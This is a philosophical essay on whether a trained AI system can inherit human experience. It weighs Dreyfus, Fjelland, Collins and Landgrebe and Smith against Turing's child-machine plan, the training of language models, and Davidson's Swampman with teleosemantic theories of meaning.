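# Can a designed system inherit human experience? The programmer's part in a learning system's development

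## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence with the breadth of human intelligence. A program that only plays chess has narrow intelligence, however well it plays. Researchers have pursued AGI since the 1950s, and for most of that time some philosophers have held that computers will never achieve it, because human intelligence grows out of a childhood, a culture and a life among people and things, which computers have not had. A common answer is that people design computers and now train them on a vast amount of human writing, so a machine can start from a history that people lived through. How good that answer is depends on how a history contributes to a mind and how much of that history a record can preserve.

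### The argument and two replies

The argument comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, revived it for the period of neural networks. In numbered form:

1. General intelligence requires growing up, belonging to a culture and acting in the world.
2. Computers do none of these.
3. So computers will not have general intelligence.

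The conclusion follows only if premise 2 covers future computers as well as present ones. Fjelland writes that computers will not reach "human-like intelligence" as long as they do not "grow up, belong to a culture, and act in the world". This would not rule out a robot that somebody actually brought up among people. The conclusion above has "general" where he writes "human-like", and he moves between the two terms on the ground that human intelligence is general. That seems a little quick, because a system could be general without being much like a human. A sceptic who has ruled out only human-like intelligence has not yet established line 3.

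Growing up here means following a developmental path, the sequence of growth, interaction and teaching through which a system acquires its adult abilities. The sceptics are people who think that general intelligence requires such a path and that computers lack one. There are two ways to dispute their view.

According to the inheritance reply, premise 2 is false. Inheritance here means having abilities, concepts or values because others went through the experiences that produced them. Lived experience, by contrast, is what a system itself goes through and is changed by. The argument is that the machine's designers and the people who wrote its training data grew up, belonged to cultures and acted in the world, and that enough of the result reaches the machine to give it a developmental path of its own, if an odd one.

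The dispensability reply denies premise 1. A childhood is how people happen to come by their intelligence, and there may be other ways. A child needs years of school to do long division and a pocket calculator never went to school. (The sceptic will answer that long division is exactly the sort of thing that does not need general intelligence.)

People often give both replies together, but the two are in tension. Anyone who relies on inheritance has granted, at least for the sake of argument, that the history matters. A machine that needed a library of human writing to get started is poor evidence that a mind can do without human history. AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go professional in 2016, offers some support for each reply. As Fjelland recounts, its developers first trained it on 150,000 games between competent players and then had it improve by playing against earlier versions of itself.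 The human games support inheritance and the self-play supports dispensability, but neither is evidence about anything beyond Go.

### What "requires" can mean

Much of the disagreement hangs on one verb in premise 1, which has at least three readings.

On the constitutive reading, nothing counts as the thing in question unless it has the history. For example, an actor might learn to march, talk and flinch exactly as a war veteran does, but he would still not be one, because having served is part of what the word means.

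On the causal reading, the history is not part of what the thing is, but nothing else could produce it. Breaking eggs, for example, is not an ingredient of an omelette, but it is the only way to get at what is inside them.

On the practical reading, which is weaker still, other routes exist but nobody could feasibly take them. In this sense, speaking Finnish like a native requires years among Finns. Someone with superhuman patience might manage it alone with recordings and grammars, but that possibility does not matter when advising students.

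Each reading needs a different kind of evidence. One good counterexample refutes a causal claim. For example, people became lastingly immune to measles by having the disease until a vaccine provided another way in the 1960s. A practical claim fails when somebody finds an easier way, as engineers fairly often do. No machine's performance could refute a constitutive claim, because a sceptic can accept every test result and still say that the ability is not intelligence. One can still ask the sceptic why they use the word that way and what would be missing.

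The requirements for the inheritance reply also depend on the reading. Under the causal and practical readings, the inherited material only has to do what the lived history would have done. Under the constitutive reading, the history has to be of the right kind, and whether a secondhand history qualifies varies from case to case. For example, a child can inherit citizenship from a parent but not veteran status.

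Fjelland says that AGI is impossible in principle, which rules out the merely practical reading but leaves the other two open. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also argue for impossibility in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, on the grounds that nobody can perfectly model or emulate a system as complex as the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023) replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they had shown AGI to be practically, not logically, impossible, and only with current mathematical techniques. Their argument is about mathematics, not childhood, but it is also worth checking which kind of impossibility is meant in any sentence of the form "a computer could never do this without that".

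### What there is to inherit

"Human experience" covers at least five different things that might pass separately from the people who had the experience to a system that did not. It helps to consider an ordinary case first, in which a baker leaves his granddaughter a thick notebook about bread.

- Information. Rye dough wants a longer rise in winter. The notebook gives her this outright.
- Skill. He could tell by touch when he had kneaded enough. He may have written three pages about it, and she will still need flour.
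- Meaning. When he wrote "sour" he was writing about a taste. She has tasted sour things and understands him. A reader who had never tasted anything might use the word faultlessly, and philosophers disagree about whether such a reader would mean by it what the baker meant. The relation at issue, which makes a symbol be about something in the world, goes by the name of grounding.
- Values. He never sold yesterday's loaf as fresh. She can learn from the notebook that he cared about this without coming to care about it.
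- Membership of a community. The other bakers in the town knew him, lent him yeast and told him off. The notebook cannot make her one of them. They have to take her in.

The answer may well differ from line to line, so showing that information passes, or that membership does not, would leave the other lines open. The readings of "requires" differ too. A constitutive claim looks strongest for membership, which is mostly a matter of having a place among certain people. For skill, the natural claim is causal or practical. Practice is how people get the baker's touch, and perhaps the only way, but if someone woke up with it, nobody would deny that she could knead.

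### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, addressed this question before the sceptics did. He lectured to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland (2004) calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing asked for fair play for the machine, pointing out that a human mathematician has had a long training and that nobody should expect a machine to do without one. The machine would need contact with human beings so that it could adapt to their standards.

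He took this further in 1948 in a report called "Intelligent Machinery". He compared the cortex of an infant to an unorganised machine, a network with largely random connections that training could put in order. He also argued that a person alone develops very little intellectual power. People have to spend their first twenty years or so absorbing others' techniques, after which they may add a few discoveries and pass them on. The whole human community therefore carries out the search for new techniques, which he called a cultural search. Turing published neither text in his lifetime, according to *The Turing Test, 1950* in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook. There, the biographer Andrew Hodges recommends reading the 1950 article "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" as their successor.

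So Turing agreed with a good part of premise 1. What he doubted was that a machine had to be left out.

Turing turned this into a plan in his 1950 article. He guessed that a machine would need about a thousand million binary digits of storage to converse competently. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might just finish the job, if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a faster method, so he considered what produces an adult mind: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that would not be called education. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short.

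Nobody would get the child program right the first time. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again, and Turing saw that this was a kind of evolution. He wrote the correspondence as three equations:

| In the experiment | In evolution |
|---|---|
| Structure of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes of the child machine | Mutations |
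| Judgment of the experimenter | Natural selection |

The last line gives the programmer a position that nobody holds in a human life. Parents and teachers start with a child whom evolution has already shaped, while Turing's experimenter does the work of both evolution and the teacher. The experimenter is also faster than evolution, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it. Machine-learning researchers would say that the experimenter supplies the prior, which is whatever a system has before it learns a given task.

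Turing knew that the machine's upbringing would be strange. It would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, and other children would make fun of it at school. He did not think this would prevent its education, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. This is a fair point about education, but a sceptic can accept it and reply that Keller had a body and a family, and that both were a large part of her life.

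Turing's plan leaves out one of the three sources he lists for an adult mind. A few lines after listing them, he says that he has divided the problem into two parts, the child program and the education process. He drops experience other than education without arguing that it does not matter. The sceptics' case is largely about this third source, which includes all the falling over, quarrelling and handling of objects that no one arranged as a lesson.

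### How people make a language model

Current language models are made by a process that resembles Turing's plan in some respects, and a recent proposal called model raising would bring it closer. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents model raising as a revival of Turing's idea. The current process runs roughly as follows.

A learning system's development begins with an architecture and an objective. The architecture is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. The network takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. At the start the parameters are random, and so are the predictions. The objective is a formula for how bad a prediction was, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that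 came next. If the text reads "the cup fell off the table and broke", and the network gave "broke" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would have given a penalty of about 0.69. People choose the network's layout and size, the way of cutting text into tokens and the formula, but they do not put in facts such as that cups can break when they fall.

Pretraining comes next and is the first and largest training stage. A program feeds in a stretch of text, works out the penalty at each token, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower it, and moves every parameter a very small step that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model has to learn grammar, geography and the fact that crockery breaks from this one procedure, and it learns them because each helps with the prediction. The developers choose which sources to collect,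 what to filter out as junk or harmful material, how much weight to give to code or to Portuguese, and when to stop. The people who wrote the text made a much larger contribution, mostly with other readers in mind.

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or more questions if the text looks like an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent with a chosen character. Typically, people write examples of good answers or select them from a model's output, and the developers train the model to predict those examples. Then people compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and the developers use the comparisons to train a second model that scores new answers as those people would. In a variant, an AI system makes the comparisons by following principles that people wrote. At this stage the developers openly decide what the model should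 be like. Drechsler and Plump see this order, with broad capabilities first and most of the work on behaviour afterwards, as the main departure from Turing's picture.

Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score can come from the model of human preferences just described, or from a program that runs code the system wrote and checks whether it works. People choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the environment in which the system acts, but they do not supply the solutions, and the system may find one that none of them had thought of.

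Turing wrote that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He concluded that a machine would also need other, "unemotional" channels. For a language model, the main one is the written record. A thousand tokens of pretraining text provide a thousand separate corrections, while a pass-or-fail verdict on an answer of the same length provides at most one bit.

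After training, developers usually freeze the parameters. The model can use anything from earlier in a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the parameters. By the definition above, the clearest candidates for lived experience are therefore in training, especially reinforcement learning, where what the model does affects what it becomes. Pretraining is harder to place among Turing's three sources. It is not the initial state, and it is hardly education, since almost nobody wrote the text as a lesson for a machine. It also isn't the other kind of experience he had in mind, because the events the text describes happened to somebody else.

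## What the sceptics say a system must live through

Premise 1 of the sceptics' argument groups together growing up, belonging to a culture and acting in the world, but its defenders emphasise different parts. Some care most about the body and its needs, while others care about company and think a fairly minimal body is enough. A few arguments usually listed with these do not depend on a childhood at all. So a machine could meet one sceptic's requirements but not another's, and a result that refutes one sceptic may not affect the others' arguments.

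### A body with needs

A person who walks into a familiar kind of room notices the chair and ignores the dust, without running through a list of facts about rooms. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, attributes this to a skill that people acquire by crawling and walking around many rooms. This skill is tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. He thought that common sense consisted largely of such skills, which was why AI researchers had failed to write it down as facts and rules.

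The most determined of those researchers was Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project was to spend ten years recording what people assume everybody else knows, for instance that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Lenat collected examples of how hard this was, such as "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to mean the dog, but if she instead pressed her nose up against it, they take "it" to mean the window. Dreyfus suspected that readers work this out by imagining what they would feel and do in front of the shop, which they can do because they have desires and a body.

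Neural networks removed part of the difficulty, because they pick up know-how from examples and nobody has to state it. Dreyfus was glad to see them replace rules, but he thought the old problem came back as soon as a network had to generalise. He told a story about an army project that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, even on photographs the researchers had kept back, but failed on a new batch. The researchers had photographed the empty forest on a cloudy day and the tanks on a sunny one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. The story may be apocryphal, but the point doesn't depend on it. Any set of examples fits many rules, and people find some of those rules natural partly because of the bodies they have. Nothing in particular would lead a network without such a body to the rule we would choose.

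Designers can rule out the odd generalisations in advance, but Dreyfus objected that the network then has the intelligence they built in for that context and no common sense for any other. He made a similar complaint about training on labelled examples, saying that the person who chooses the examples is "furnishing the intelligence".

Dreyfus had a higher opinion of reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher who knows the right answer. A backgammon program had already reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But somebody has to write the rule that scores the system's performance. The rules of backgammon settle who has won, but there is no such rule for judging how well it went when a guest brought wine instead of flowers. People manage without one, Dreyfus argued, because they sense directly, through their needs, desires and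 emotions, whether what they are doing is appropriate. If these depend on a vulnerable body and an upbringing in a culture, a learning machine would need something similar.

Dreyfus's claim about where a sense of what matters comes from is causal, and he did not present it as a proof. He wrote that nobody had shown AI to be impossible, and that building a device enough like us to learn in our world seemed at least as unlikely as making Cyc work. He was writing before developers trained scoring models on people's comparisons of answers. Such a model scores the wine and the flowers without anyone stating a rule. Dreyfus could rightly object that the needs behind the score still belong to the people who made the comparisons. But he argued that a machine could not get the guidance, and a machine trained this way gets some of it from those people.

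### Madeleine

A woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine is the best-known test case for how much of a body a mind needs. She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. A television documentary that contrasted Dreyfus with Lenat used her case to dismiss the claim that intelligence needs a body.

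He replied in the 1992 book that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She was expert at talking with people, and she had physical and emotional feelings and a body, with an inside and an outside, that others could move around in the world. All this let her imagine what the books described. He concluded only that the case leaves open the possibility that bodily skills and imagination are necessary for getting common sense even from books. This is enough to answer Lenat's side, which had claimed that the case settled the matter, but it doesn't show that the body was necessary.

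Collins, who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years, thinks instead that people become competent through social embedding, which means learning a language and its practices by taking part in the community that has them. He writes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) that in some senses "language contains practice". Someone who talks with practitioners for long enough can become hard to tell from them in conversation without ever doing what they do, and he has run imitation games to test this. On that view Madeleine is not very surprising, because she had missed most of the practice but almost none of the talk.

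Both accounts fit Madeleine, because she had a body, however limited, and a good deal of company. Separating them would take a person with company and no body at all, and there are no such people. A language model can't fill that gap, because although it has no body, it also lacks Madeleine's kind of company during pretraining. The people who read to her could notice when she had misunderstood, and she could interrupt them.

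### What Collins finds missing from language models

Collins divides human socialisation into stages. The first takes place in the family, where a child learns a spoken language and basic moral concepts. The second is school, where the child learns written language, and the third is specialist training. Collins argues that a language model starts most of the way through the second stage and has nothing corresponding to the first.

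He speculates (his word) about what is lost as a result. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time, which gives the child the idea that the world is stable and that some statements about it are true. The internet offers every opinion but has no one in the parent's role. He connects this with ChatGPT's fabrications. When he asked it who he was, it credited him with six books. He could find no trace of one, another had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, and two were altered titles of books by other people.

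Collins imagines a conscious newborn who can miraculously read and whose whole introduction to the world is the internet. He thinks the baby would not form a stable picture of the world, because nobody has told it what to read and whom to trust. The example is his reply to philosophers who would say that the machine's real problem is that it isn't conscious.

The sceptics' argument seems strongest where writers disagree. Collins grants that models learn fluent English because nearly everyone whose text they learn from writes fluently. The same is true of many everyday facts, since hardly anyone online claims that a rattle is a dog. A model could get a fair amount of stability from such agreement, but it would still have trouble with vaccines, about which writers disagree.

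He thinks machines might acquire an equivalent of the first stage if they came to understand speech and recognise objects well enough. This view is closer to the practical reading of "requires" than to the other two.

His later work shifts the emphasis from morals to where the models get their information. *More problems of large language models*, a follow-up, sorts their failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to this source. Collins and Thorne (2026) give an example in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Collins had once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them remarked that it was professionally done, with clear figures and well-explained equations, but they all ignored it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, he had little record of accomplishment, the citations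 stayed within a small circle, and the style was wrong in ways that were hard to specify. Physicists learn to make such judgements largely by talking within a closed group, and little of that talk is ever written down.

Collins and Thorne conclude that neural networks come much closer to being part of human society than earlier AI did, but are still not fully part of it. A model can do well where a science is settled and the literature is reliable, but it is weak at the research front, where experts are still discussing the questions. Collins and Thorne require much less of a system than Dreyfus did. Recording physicists' informal conversations might even close some of the gap, although it would not make the model a colleague whom they trusted with rumours.

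### Two arguments that do not turn on a childhood

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became a critic of his field. As Fjelland summarises his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, human reason includes prudence, the ability to decide rightly in a concrete situation, and wisdom, the ability to see the whole. In this view, neither is algorithmic, so computers cannot replace human reason, and they should not. A person may well need an upbringing to become prudent, but if prudence is not algorithmic, no upbringing could give it to a machine that runs algorithms. The argument therefore does not depend on whether the machine has had a childhood.

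Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can completely model the brain, and their argument differs from Dreyfus's in the same way. As Fjelland (2024) explains in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, they start from the premise that an artificial system needs a mathematical model of whatever it simulates. They point out that nobody can model even an archaeon, a very simple single-celled organism, because it involves more than 100,000 interacting biomolecules.

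If the argument works, it excludes both a rack of servers and a robot that a loving family has raised for twenty years. It also means that the inheritance reply doesn't answer Landgrebe and Smith, who never said that the problem with the machine was its lack of a past.

Landgrebe and Smith ask how long a speaker should pause in a conversation. The answer depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's standing, and on whether he has just looked at his phone. They use the example to argue that too many systems are involved for anyone to model. Their argument can look close to Dreyfus's, since he could have used the same example to say that people learn how long to pause by living among others.

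The weak point is probably the first step. The people who train a language model adjust its parameters until its predictions improve, without writing equations for a speaker's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that the trained network is itself a mathematical model and must be incomplete, and no doubt it is. But people also hold conversations with a very incomplete understanding of each other, so the question is how complete a model has to be for general intelligence.

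### Fjelland's argument

Fjelland takes up Dreyfus's case and adds an argument about causes. It runs roughly like this:

1. Much of human knowledge is tacit, so programmers cannot write it into a program.
2. Neural networks can learn tacit knowledge from examples, but only within an idealised world.
3. Human-like intelligence needs causal knowledge of the real world, and to get that one has to intervene in it.
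4. Computers cannot intervene, because they are not in the world. They have no bodies, do not grow up and do not belong to a culture.
5. So computers will not have general intelligence.

For step 1 he draws on Michael Polanyi, the scientist and philosopher who introduced the term "tacit knowledge". A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and so travels in a series of slight curves. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it would not help them. Polanyi thought that science rests on similar skills, which an apprentice learns from a master because textbooks do not contain them.

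In step 2, Fjelland concedes that computers can handle tacit knowledge. Expert Go players often judge a position by intuition and can say only that it has "good shape", and AlphaGo learned to judge positions too. But he adds that this knowledge belongs to an idealised world like that of mathematical physics. In Go, only a stone's colour and position matter, the rules cover every case, and nobody disputes who won.

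After this concession, Fjelland's argument depends mostly on the word "idealised". Ordinary text is a difficult case for it, because language has no complete set of rules and much of what people write is about the everyday world that he contrasts with Go. He could fairly reply that text is still a selection that people have made and turned into numbers. But a selection from everyday life differs from a board game, and success with it is a different kind of success.

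Step 3 starts from the fact that if A is correlated with B, then B is correlated with A, whereas a cause produces its effect and not the reverse. To find the direction, one removes the supposed cause and sees whether the effect disappears. Fjelland's example is John Snow, a London doctor during the cholera epidemic of about 1850. Customers of a water company that drew from a polluted stretch of the Thames had 315 deaths per 10,000 households, while those of a rival company had 37. Snow suspected the water and sealed a pump that he thought was infected, and according to Fjelland the epidemic ended.

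This supports the claim that somebody has to intervene. It does not follow that everyone who has the knowledge must have done so. Almost everyone who knows that dirty water spreads cholera got it from another person or a book. Fjelland's other medical example is even less helpful to him. Researchers could hardly make one group smoke for thirty years and wait, so they compared people who had lung cancer with people who did not and tried to keep everything else equal. They established the cause without the experiment. (A sceptic might reply that they knew what to keep equal only because they had spent their lives pushing and dropping things. That is a better argument, but it is about childhood and not about experiments.)

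Step 4 is true of a program that labels photographs, but less clearly true of a language model that writes software. When such a model looks for a fault, it can change one line, run the program again and see whether the fault has gone, and it may do this many times during a long task. That is an intervention by Fjelland's own account of how one finds a cause. He could reply that the inside of a computer is another idealised world. But he would then be conceding that machines can intervene and objecting only that they do so in the wrong places, and giving the system a robot arm would begin to meet that objection.

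### From human-like to general

To get from "not human-like" in step 4 to "not general" in step 5, Fjelland needs the further claim that nothing could be general without being human-like.

Fjelland's best support for that claim is a thought experiment by the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist has a waiting room full of patients with nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a terror of being watched by people who will hurt them. He does his best, but they get worse. Then Roszak reveals that the office is in Buchenwald and the patients are prisoners. Fjelland takes this to show that we understand people by understanding their situation, and that we can do this to a degree because we are in the world too. Since a general intelligence ought to be able to deal with people, he concludes that it would also have to be in the world.

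That is a reasonable thing to ask of general intelligence, and the example makes the request vivid. But the observer at first lacks a fact about where the office is, and readers learn that fact from a sentence. They may then need their own experience of fear to take it in. Fjelland grants that few readers could put themselves in a prisoner's place, yet he counts what they grasp as understanding. So people who have never been near a camp can understand something of it through words and loosely similar experiences. If understanding comes in degrees like this, it is hard to see why computers could have none.

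He also uses only two categories, narrow and general, and says that progress in the first is not progress in the second. This was a fair description of the field in 2020. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. A language model that translates letters, writes programs and explains tenancy law may not be general, but it does too many different things for "narrow" to describe it well.

### How the predictions have fared

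Much of Fjelland's evidence was about what machines could not do in 2020, and some of it quickly became outdated. In a 2008 chatbot contest, a judge asked a program whose hand he would be holding if they took each other's hand. It replied about living in eternity. Fjelland later put a similar question to Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the contest several times. It answered correctly and called the question dumb. Fjelland says any child could have explained why the question was dumb, but when he asked Mitsuku, it changed the subject, then forgot the question, and finally asked why it existed.

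Mitsuku's developer wrote its responses by hand as patterns to match, so its failure tells us little about systems that learn. A current language model will answer the question and explain why it is a strange thing to ask. It will also describe what happens when somebody pushes a cup off a table, and explain why the fall causes the noise and not the other way round. Fjelland took the demand for causal understanding from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, who wanted machines to answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old does. They wrote in 2018 that learning programs had made no progress on this in thirty years. Such programs have since made progress, at least on familiar questions.

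Familiar questions are weak evidence, however, because the training text is full of the answers. Collins and Thorne illustrate this with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. The puzzle is so well known that a small change to the wording can trip up a model. If the doors were made of glass, for instance, the contestant could see the car, but a model might still advise switching. ChatGPT failed a "dumb" version of the problem in 2023, and models were solving it a year or so later. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to people, who had meanwhile written about the failure or corrected it by hand. They then gave a new version to a panel of models and a panel of humans, and the two panels' answers differed starkly. They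 expect the models to catch up on the new version too, by the same means.

Collins and Thorne's explanation could easily become impossible to disprove, because they could take any failure as evidence that a model cannot reason and attribute any success to an answer somebody had already written down. New puzzles make the explanation testable. If models regularly solved them the first time, before anyone had discussed them, that would count strongly against it. The 2026 result favours Collins and Thorne for the models they tested and the puzzle they chose, and they acknowledge that future developments could undermine their arguments.

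Dreyfus's longer record of predictions is mixed. He expected the attempt to build common sense out of facts and rules to be over by the end of the century, and he was largely right. Collins says Dreyfus also predicted that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In Dreyfus's defence, Collins says everyone was surprised by how little further ahead a computer had to calculate to win. Dreyfus did worst on neural networks, which in 1992 he thought were probably just getting their "deserved chance to fail".

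Fjelland was right that IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz, would not become a super-doctor. He also took the losses of DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, as a sign that its methods did not carry over from games to serious problems. Those losses reached 572 million dollars in 2018. Later in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Fjelland could rightly call AlphaFold narrow AI, but it still solved a serious problem of the kind he had taken the losses to rule out. Collins and Thorne say that critics had declared most of AI's breakthroughs impossible, though they think such critics help by making clear what the next machine has to do.

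The sceptics' failed predictions were mostly about performance. They were better at explaining why a particular method would not work than at predicting that no method would.

### Whether performance is enough

The sceptics answer that performance is not understanding. Their favourite illustration is ELIZA. Weizenbaum knew that his program understood nothing, and he was surprised that its users believed it did. A fluent machine can therefore fool people who are not on their guard, and a more fluent one will fool more of them.

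Fjelland's 2024 paper applies this to ChatGPT and GPT-4. He calls their performance impressive but says they have the same weaknesses Dreyfus pointed out fifty years earlier. He argues that because a computer is not in the world, it cannot in principle tell an object from its representation, or reality from appearance. He concludes that chatbots will "always remain unreliable".

The distinction between conversing and understanding is sound as far as it goes, since a parrot can say "good morning" without knowing what it means. But Fjelland cannot very well disregard good conversations while counting bad ones as evidence that a machine understands nothing. In 2020 he had argued that computers would fail the Turing test because they were not in the world and so had no understanding. That argument makes the ability to hold a conversation a consequence of understanding, which is why the exchange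 with Mitsuku was worth printing. If a machine can converse perfectly well and still understand nothing, then Mitsuku's bad conversation was not much of a reason to think that it understood nothing.

He hasn't given up evidence altogether, because the claim about reliability is a useful prediction. It would be more useful with a number, since people confuse appearance with reality fairly often, and even a chatbot that made fewer mistakes than a careful librarian would be unreliable by some standard. The sceptics also disagree about what causes the mistakes. Fjelland blames the machine's absence from the world and offers no cure. Collins blames its lack of a family and thinks better technology might supply a substitute, while Collins and Thorne blame the written sources. If better training text alone made a model reliable, that would count against Fjelland but hardly against Collins and Thorne.

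A sceptic can avoid all such tests by making the requirement constitutive. But then it is no longer a claim about what machines will be able to do, and people listened to Dreyfus because he made predictions of that kind. The sceptic would still have to explain why it should matter how a system acquired an ability it now has.

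## Whether history matters once the present state is fixed

No machine's performance could refute the constitutive reading of premise 1, but philosophers can test such claims by imagining a being that is physically identical to a normal adult but has no past, and asking what it would lack.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson told the best-known story of this sort in his 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind", later reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001). He is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

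The story supports a short argument about ability:

1. What a body does next depends on its present physical state and on what it meets.
2. Swampman starts in Davidson's physical state and meets what Davidson would have met.
3. So Swampman will do whatever Davidson would have done.
4. Swampman has no past.
5. So being able to do these things does not consist in having a past.

Only line 1 might look doubtful, and it means that the past affects the present only through the traces it has left. A woman who learned to cycle at six can cycle at forty because the practice changed her brain. If those changes are present, the practice itself makes no further difference. If physics involves chance, Swampman has the same odds as Davidson of doing any given thing. The argument doesn't explain how anything could get into such a state except through a freak lightning strike.

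Davidson used Swampman to support the view that meaning depends on history, although *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters, 2014) presents the example as his challenge to theories of that kind. Other philosophers have used it as such a challenge. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. Nor does Swampman mean anything by "house", since he did not learn the sound in circumstances that would give it a meaning. Davidson could not see how Swampman had any thoughts at all.

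Donald Davidson compared meaning to sunburn. Two people may have indistinguishable patches of red skin, but only a patch caused by the sun is sunburn. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, even though calling it sunburn means saying that the sun caused it. Similarly, he thought, a belief about water is a state of the person who has it, but it is about water partly because of how that person came to use the word. Someone who grew up with a different liquid that looked and tasted the same would have a belief about that liquid, even if the two people's brains matched exactly.

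This is a respectable view of meaning, but the comparison doesn't support the sceptics' case enough. A pharmacist would recommend the same cream to both people. If Swampman's lack of meaning is like the second person's lack of sunburn, it will never affect what he does, and he will repair a tap or explain a poem as well as Davidson would have.

Davidson also requires much less history than a childhood. In a footnote he denies that an accidentally or artificially created object could not think. Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history that connects him with things in the world. Davidson doesn't say how much time, or suggest that Swampman must be educated again. He also doesn't require people to learn every word through direct contact with its object. They can learn "moon" without ever seeing the moon, he says, provided that thought and language as a whole rest on some direct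 connections with things.

### How a past could give a thought its meaning

Davidson's verdict leaves it unclear why a thought's origin should settle what it is about. One explanation starts from biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because pumping is what helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, which is why we can say something is wrong with it.

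Teleosemantic theories explain meaning in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. To call this a mistake, we need a standard for what that brain state is supposed to respond to. According to these theories, the standard comes from the role that states of this type played in the past, which explains why the brain still has them.

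Evolution could supply such a past, but so could conditioning within a single life, which the philosopher Fred Dretske appealed to. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar when a tone sounds. Some state of its brain correlates with the tone, and because of that correlation, training gives the state control over the pressing. From then on the state has the function of indicating the tone, and it can perform that function badly. Swampman has neither kind of past, so on this account nothing in his head has a function or is about anything, at least until he has learned something himself.

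In *On Swampkinds*, Ruth Millikan (1996) claims that a thinker needs both the right evolutionary history and the right individual history. She argues for the individual history against people who hope to explain what thoughts are about from the present alone. They would say that Swampman's thoughts are about Davidson's wife because she triggers them. But Swampman may mistake her sister for her in the garden and never find out, so his actual responses are not a reliable guide. Neither are his possible responses, because somebody has to decide which possibilities count. He would not respond to Davidson's wife if she wore a perfect disguise, and he would respond to a lookalike who moved from Australia to Berkeley.

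Millikan argues that counting only what Swampman would do in normal conditions doesn't solve the problem, because normal conditions for using a concept depend on how the individual acquired it. She can tell a beech from an elm at some distance in reasonable light, but not so easily an elm from an ash, because of how her experience tuned her. No experience has tuned Swampman, so he has no normal conditions, and nothing makes his concept refer to his wife rather than the lookalike.

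Millikan admits that part of this argument only shifts the burden of proof, since she has examined some proposals but not every possible one. Another problem is that a history of selection does not always determine what a state represents. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies and most of which are food. All three descriptions fit the past in which snapping helped frogs survive, so it is unclear whether the frog's brain represents a fly, a meal or a moving speck. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that selection cannot settle what a thought is about. Karen Neander, a defender of teleosemantics, answered that a frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value, so selection can only have favoured it for detecting the speck. Her answer is sensible for perception but helps less with a thought about tomorrow, because tomorrow's events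 do not cause the thought.

Millikan's argument that the evolutionary past matters is about what a science of psychology can cover. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs are copies of earlier frogs and similar pressures have kept them alike. Millikan calls a group a real kind if there is a good reason why studying one member tells us about the others, as with 1969 Plymouth Valiants. Humans are a real kind. Swampman and Davidson are another, but for a different reason, which is that their insides match. No real kind contains both Swampman and humans in general, because nothing connects what humans are like with what a swamp might produce. She concludes that Swampman's organs have no functions, so thinking is no more the function of his brain than making good soup is. She also holds that an activity without a purpose isn't thinking, and therefore that Swampman doesn't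 think.

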